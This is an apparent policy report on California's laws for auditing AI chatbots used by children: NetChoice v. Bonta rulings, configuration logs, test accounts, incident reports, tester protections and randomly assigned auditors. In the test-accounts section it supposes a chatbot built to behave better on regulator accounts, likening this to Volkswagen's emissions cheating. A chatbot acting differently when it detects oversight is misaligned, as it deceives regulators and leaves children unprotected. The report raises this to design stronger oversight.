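California argued that the law regulated how businesses handled children's data and designed their products, without restricting what they published. The Act's wording partly supports this, since it defines the DPIA as a survey of risks that arise from a business's "data management practices". The state also pointed out that the reports would be confidential. Other industries regularly have to write risk reports for regulators.

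In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the DPIA requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that making a company give its opinion on whether its service could expose children to harmful content was compelled speech, even if only an official read it. The company also had to plan how to reduce that exposure, which in the court's view made it a censor of lawful material on the state's behalf. A law of this kind survives only if the state has no less restrictive way to protect children, and the court thought California had some, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and educating families.

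The court also left California room to require reports on data practices and product design that don't ask whether children would see harmful content. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* made the same distinction, noting that ordinary privacy protections often survive legal challenges. NetChoice focused more on the court's objection to turning companies into "roving censors".

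After the appeals court sent most of the case back, the lower court blocked the entire law again in March 2025. The Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided on March 12, reversed much of that order because NetChoice had not gathered enough evidence about all the services the law covered to justify blocking the whole law or its requirement to estimate users' ages. The judges kept the block on four limits on the use of children's data and on a ban on manipulative design because the wording was too vague. The DPIA requirement was not part of this appeal and remains blocked.

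Both sides called the result a victory. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) described it as "a huge win", while NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked. NetChoice's account is closer to the practical position for an auditor, because the DPIA was the most useful part of the law. EPIC argued that the legislature could remove the vague terms and keep the rest, and noted that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina omit those terms.

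Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the law might stay unenforced for some time, because the state had previously agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice renewed its challenge. No later ruling appears to have been reported. All these decisions are also preliminary, since they rest on predictions of who will win and do not settle the case.

Adam's Law could face a similar challenge because it also requires companies to assess harm to children, including severe psychological harm, and reduce the risks they find. California can answer that a chatbot's replies are the company's own product, not other people's posts, and that the law mostly requires test methods and results, not opinions. The second answer is stronger because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

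The 2024 ruling is a much smaller obstacle to a regulator that does its own testing. If officials write the questions, define a harmful reply and count the results, the company does not have to express an opinion. An order to change the replies could still raise a First Amendment problem, but the regulator would already have the evidence from its tests.

### Records of each configuration

The law could require every chatbot company to keep the log of configurations that an assessor would need. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification" but lets the company decide which changes are substantial, and it does not explicitly require a log of smaller changes.

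Storing a chatbot's instructions would cost almost nothing. Instructions of 5,000 words take up about 30 kilobytes, so saving a full copy after each of ten daily changes would take about 110 megabytes a year. Keeping old models is harder, because the supplier owns them and may retire them. A law would have to require suppliers to keep each model, and a way to run it, for a few years.

Companies can reasonably object that their instructions are trade secrets that rivals could copy if a regulator's files leaked. A company could keep the files itself and send the regulator only a digital fingerprint of each version on the day it goes live. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the regulator later demands the file, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the file. The regulator would still need to check the company's servers occasionally.

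### Test accounts and test copies

Under another proposal, companies would have to supply regulators with accounts that their systems treat as children's. Officials could then test a chatbot without giving false details or getting past an age check. But the company would know which accounts belonged to the regulator. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted, and a company could much more easily make its chatbot behave better on the regulator's accounts. Officials should therefore also open some ordinary accounts in secret.

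A test copy of the whole system, with the same model, instructions and filters, would suit large tests better. Software could hold 30,000 conversations with it without slowing the service down or using any child's data. The regulator would have to check that the copy matched the live product, which it could do by sending both the same 1,000 prompts. If the copy gave 20 harmful replies and the live product gave 40, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the match, because matching systems would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100. If the live product gave 25, the regulator would need to send more prompts, because matching systems would produce such a gap nearly half the time.

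### Samples of real conversations

Regulators could also get a legal right to sample stored chats, but officials would then be reading children's private conversations. US federal law might also prevent this. The Stored Communications Act generally stops some online services from giving the government the contents of messages without a warrant or the user's consent, but it is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. Adam's Law does not require companies to do anything that violates federal law, so a state could not solve this problem alone.

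Having an auditor read the sample on the company's premises might avoid much of this difficulty. California law already provides for on-site review, but it does not name conversations among the things an auditor may see.

Adam's Law requires companies to keep some chats for at least three years, but the duty depends on what the company did at the time. If a company decides that a child is in imminent danger, it must either notify a linked parent's account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Lecher's report described the alert to parents as a requirement, but the text allows either. The company must keep the conversation once it notifies a parent, or once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. If the child has no linked parent account, the company would provide the helpline and, on a plain reading, could then delete the conversation.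 Lawmakers could fix this by making the duty begin when the company decides that a child is in imminent danger.

### Incident reports

A 2025 California law lets the largest AI developers and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law concerns catastrophic risks, so one child's conversation would not normally count as an incident. Under Adam's Law, each chatbot company must let outsiders report incidents to it, and the attorney general must set up a system for consumer complaints by 2028.

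Neither law requires a company that learns of a child's death to tell the state. American makers of medical devices must report within 30 days any death their product may have caused, and a similar rule for chatbots would have let officials investigate Character.AI before the first lawsuit. The rule would have to cover suspected links, because a company that had to be sure of the cause would almost never report.

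Incident counts can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose 1,000 children in crisis use each of two chatbots. One company detects 900 of them and the other detects 90, so the second looks ten times safer. CalChamber (2026), the California business lobby, made a related objection to an early draft of Adam's Law, warning that companies would write less candid risk assessments if plaintiffs could use them in court. One answer comes from aviation, where American pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system. A chatbot company could get similar protection for what it reports, but not for failing to act on it.

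### Protection for outside testers

Campaign groups and journalists who register a false age may break a company's terms, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, but a smaller group might not have been able to afford the defence. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but it does not cover posing as a 12-year-old to a chatbot, and it does not stop companies from suing.

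A law could protect testers who pose only as fictional children, collect no real users' data and give the company a short time to respond before publishing. Companies would worry that people misusing a chatbot could claim to be testers. That claim would be harder to make if testers registered each test in advance with a regulator, which would keep it secret from the company.

Sexual material needs separate rules because a tester who gets a chatbot to produce sexual images of a child may commit a crime, whatever the motive. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests legally. Letting anyone run them would be a mistake, since the images are harmful in themselves.

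### Auditors whom the company does not choose

Adam's Law calls for an independent outside auditor but leaves each company to arrange its own audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The funder Omidyar Network (2026) supported both AB 1405 and SB 813. SB 813 sets up organisations to assess AI systems from January 1, 2027, under a scheme that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

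A register keeps out unqualified auditors, but a company can still hire the most lenient firm on it. Under a stronger proposal, the state would assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Auditors chosen by the factories had often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee and spot-checked reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Harmful chatbot replies are harder to measure than emissions, but an auditor that wants repeat business is under the same pressure to be lenient.

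CalChamber opposed compulsory audits partly on practical grounds. It argued that European rules had cost companies millions of dollars in outside fees because there were few qualified auditors and each audit ran into the next. It also doubted that any auditing firm could judge a platform's effects on minors, since academic researchers still disagree about them. That objection is fair if an auditor has to judge whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonely, but much weaker if the auditor has to check whether the chatbot encourages self-harm in a sample of conversations.

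Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 20 percent for one earning $10 million. California exempted smaller companies until 2032 for this reason, although revenue is a poor measure of the danger to a company's users. A regulator could instead run the same automated test on every chatbot with many child users and order a full audit only when the results were bad.

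### Who would do the work

Agencies would also need money. In August 2025, the California agency responsible for the register of auditors estimated its cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the committee expected "major costs annually" for the attorney general's public report on audits. Lawmakers later dropped the report.

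Testing might need fewer people than this suggests. Suppose a regulator tests 20 chatbots every quarter with 3,000 automated conversations each, or 240,000 conversations a year. If software flags 5 percent as possibly harmful and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 1,000 hours. Reviewing an equal number of unflagged conversations would double that to 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. The agency would spend far more on engineers to maintain the tests and lawyers to defend the results.

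### Parents' tools or duties on companies

Not everyone thinks regulators should do this at all. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues for transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. She wants operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag" that a parent sets once on a device. Apps would check for it and block children from age-restricted content, without collecting more information about anyone. She also favours parental controls over time spent and privacy settings, disclosure of paid content, industry standards, and specific rules for conversations about suicide. She opposes age checks for all users, time limits set by law, and bans on targeted advertising, and thinks policymakers scapegoat chatbots' flattery.

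Her approach allows for differences among families and avoids most of the First Amendment problem. The flag is similar to what California already plans to use, since Adam's Law relies on age information from operating systems and app stores. It would also help auditors, because the company would no longer be the only source of the label marking an account as a child's. But children whose parents never set the flag would still count as adults.

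Parental controls do not show whether a chatbot's safeguards work. A parent can limit a child to an hour a day without learning what the chatbot said in that hour, and none of Ambrose's ten recommendations makes anyone responsible for checking.

Common Sense Media has pressed for much stronger duties than those in SB 243, which its chief executive, James Steyer, called "basically a Nothing Burger," according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The group supported AB 1064, a rival bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The argument for the bill is that children should not be the ones who discover a product's faults, and that the company is best placed to find them first. But however many tests a chatbot passes, they cannot show that it is incapable of a harmful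 reply. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it might amount to a total ban for minors.

Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have required independent audits and sent the reports to the state. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped it. The measure would have given officials more access to audit reports than the law that replaced it.

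Critics of both laws think California is moving too fast. Shekhovtsova (2026), in *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety*, objects that the state is adding restrictions before it has enough data to know whether the earlier ones work. CalChamber also asked lawmakers to learn from SB 243 first. That is sensible, but SB 243 will produce little to learn from. Its first annual reports, due from July 2027, will count referrals to crisis services. If that number rises, the reports will not show whether more children are in danger or a company has become better at noticing them.
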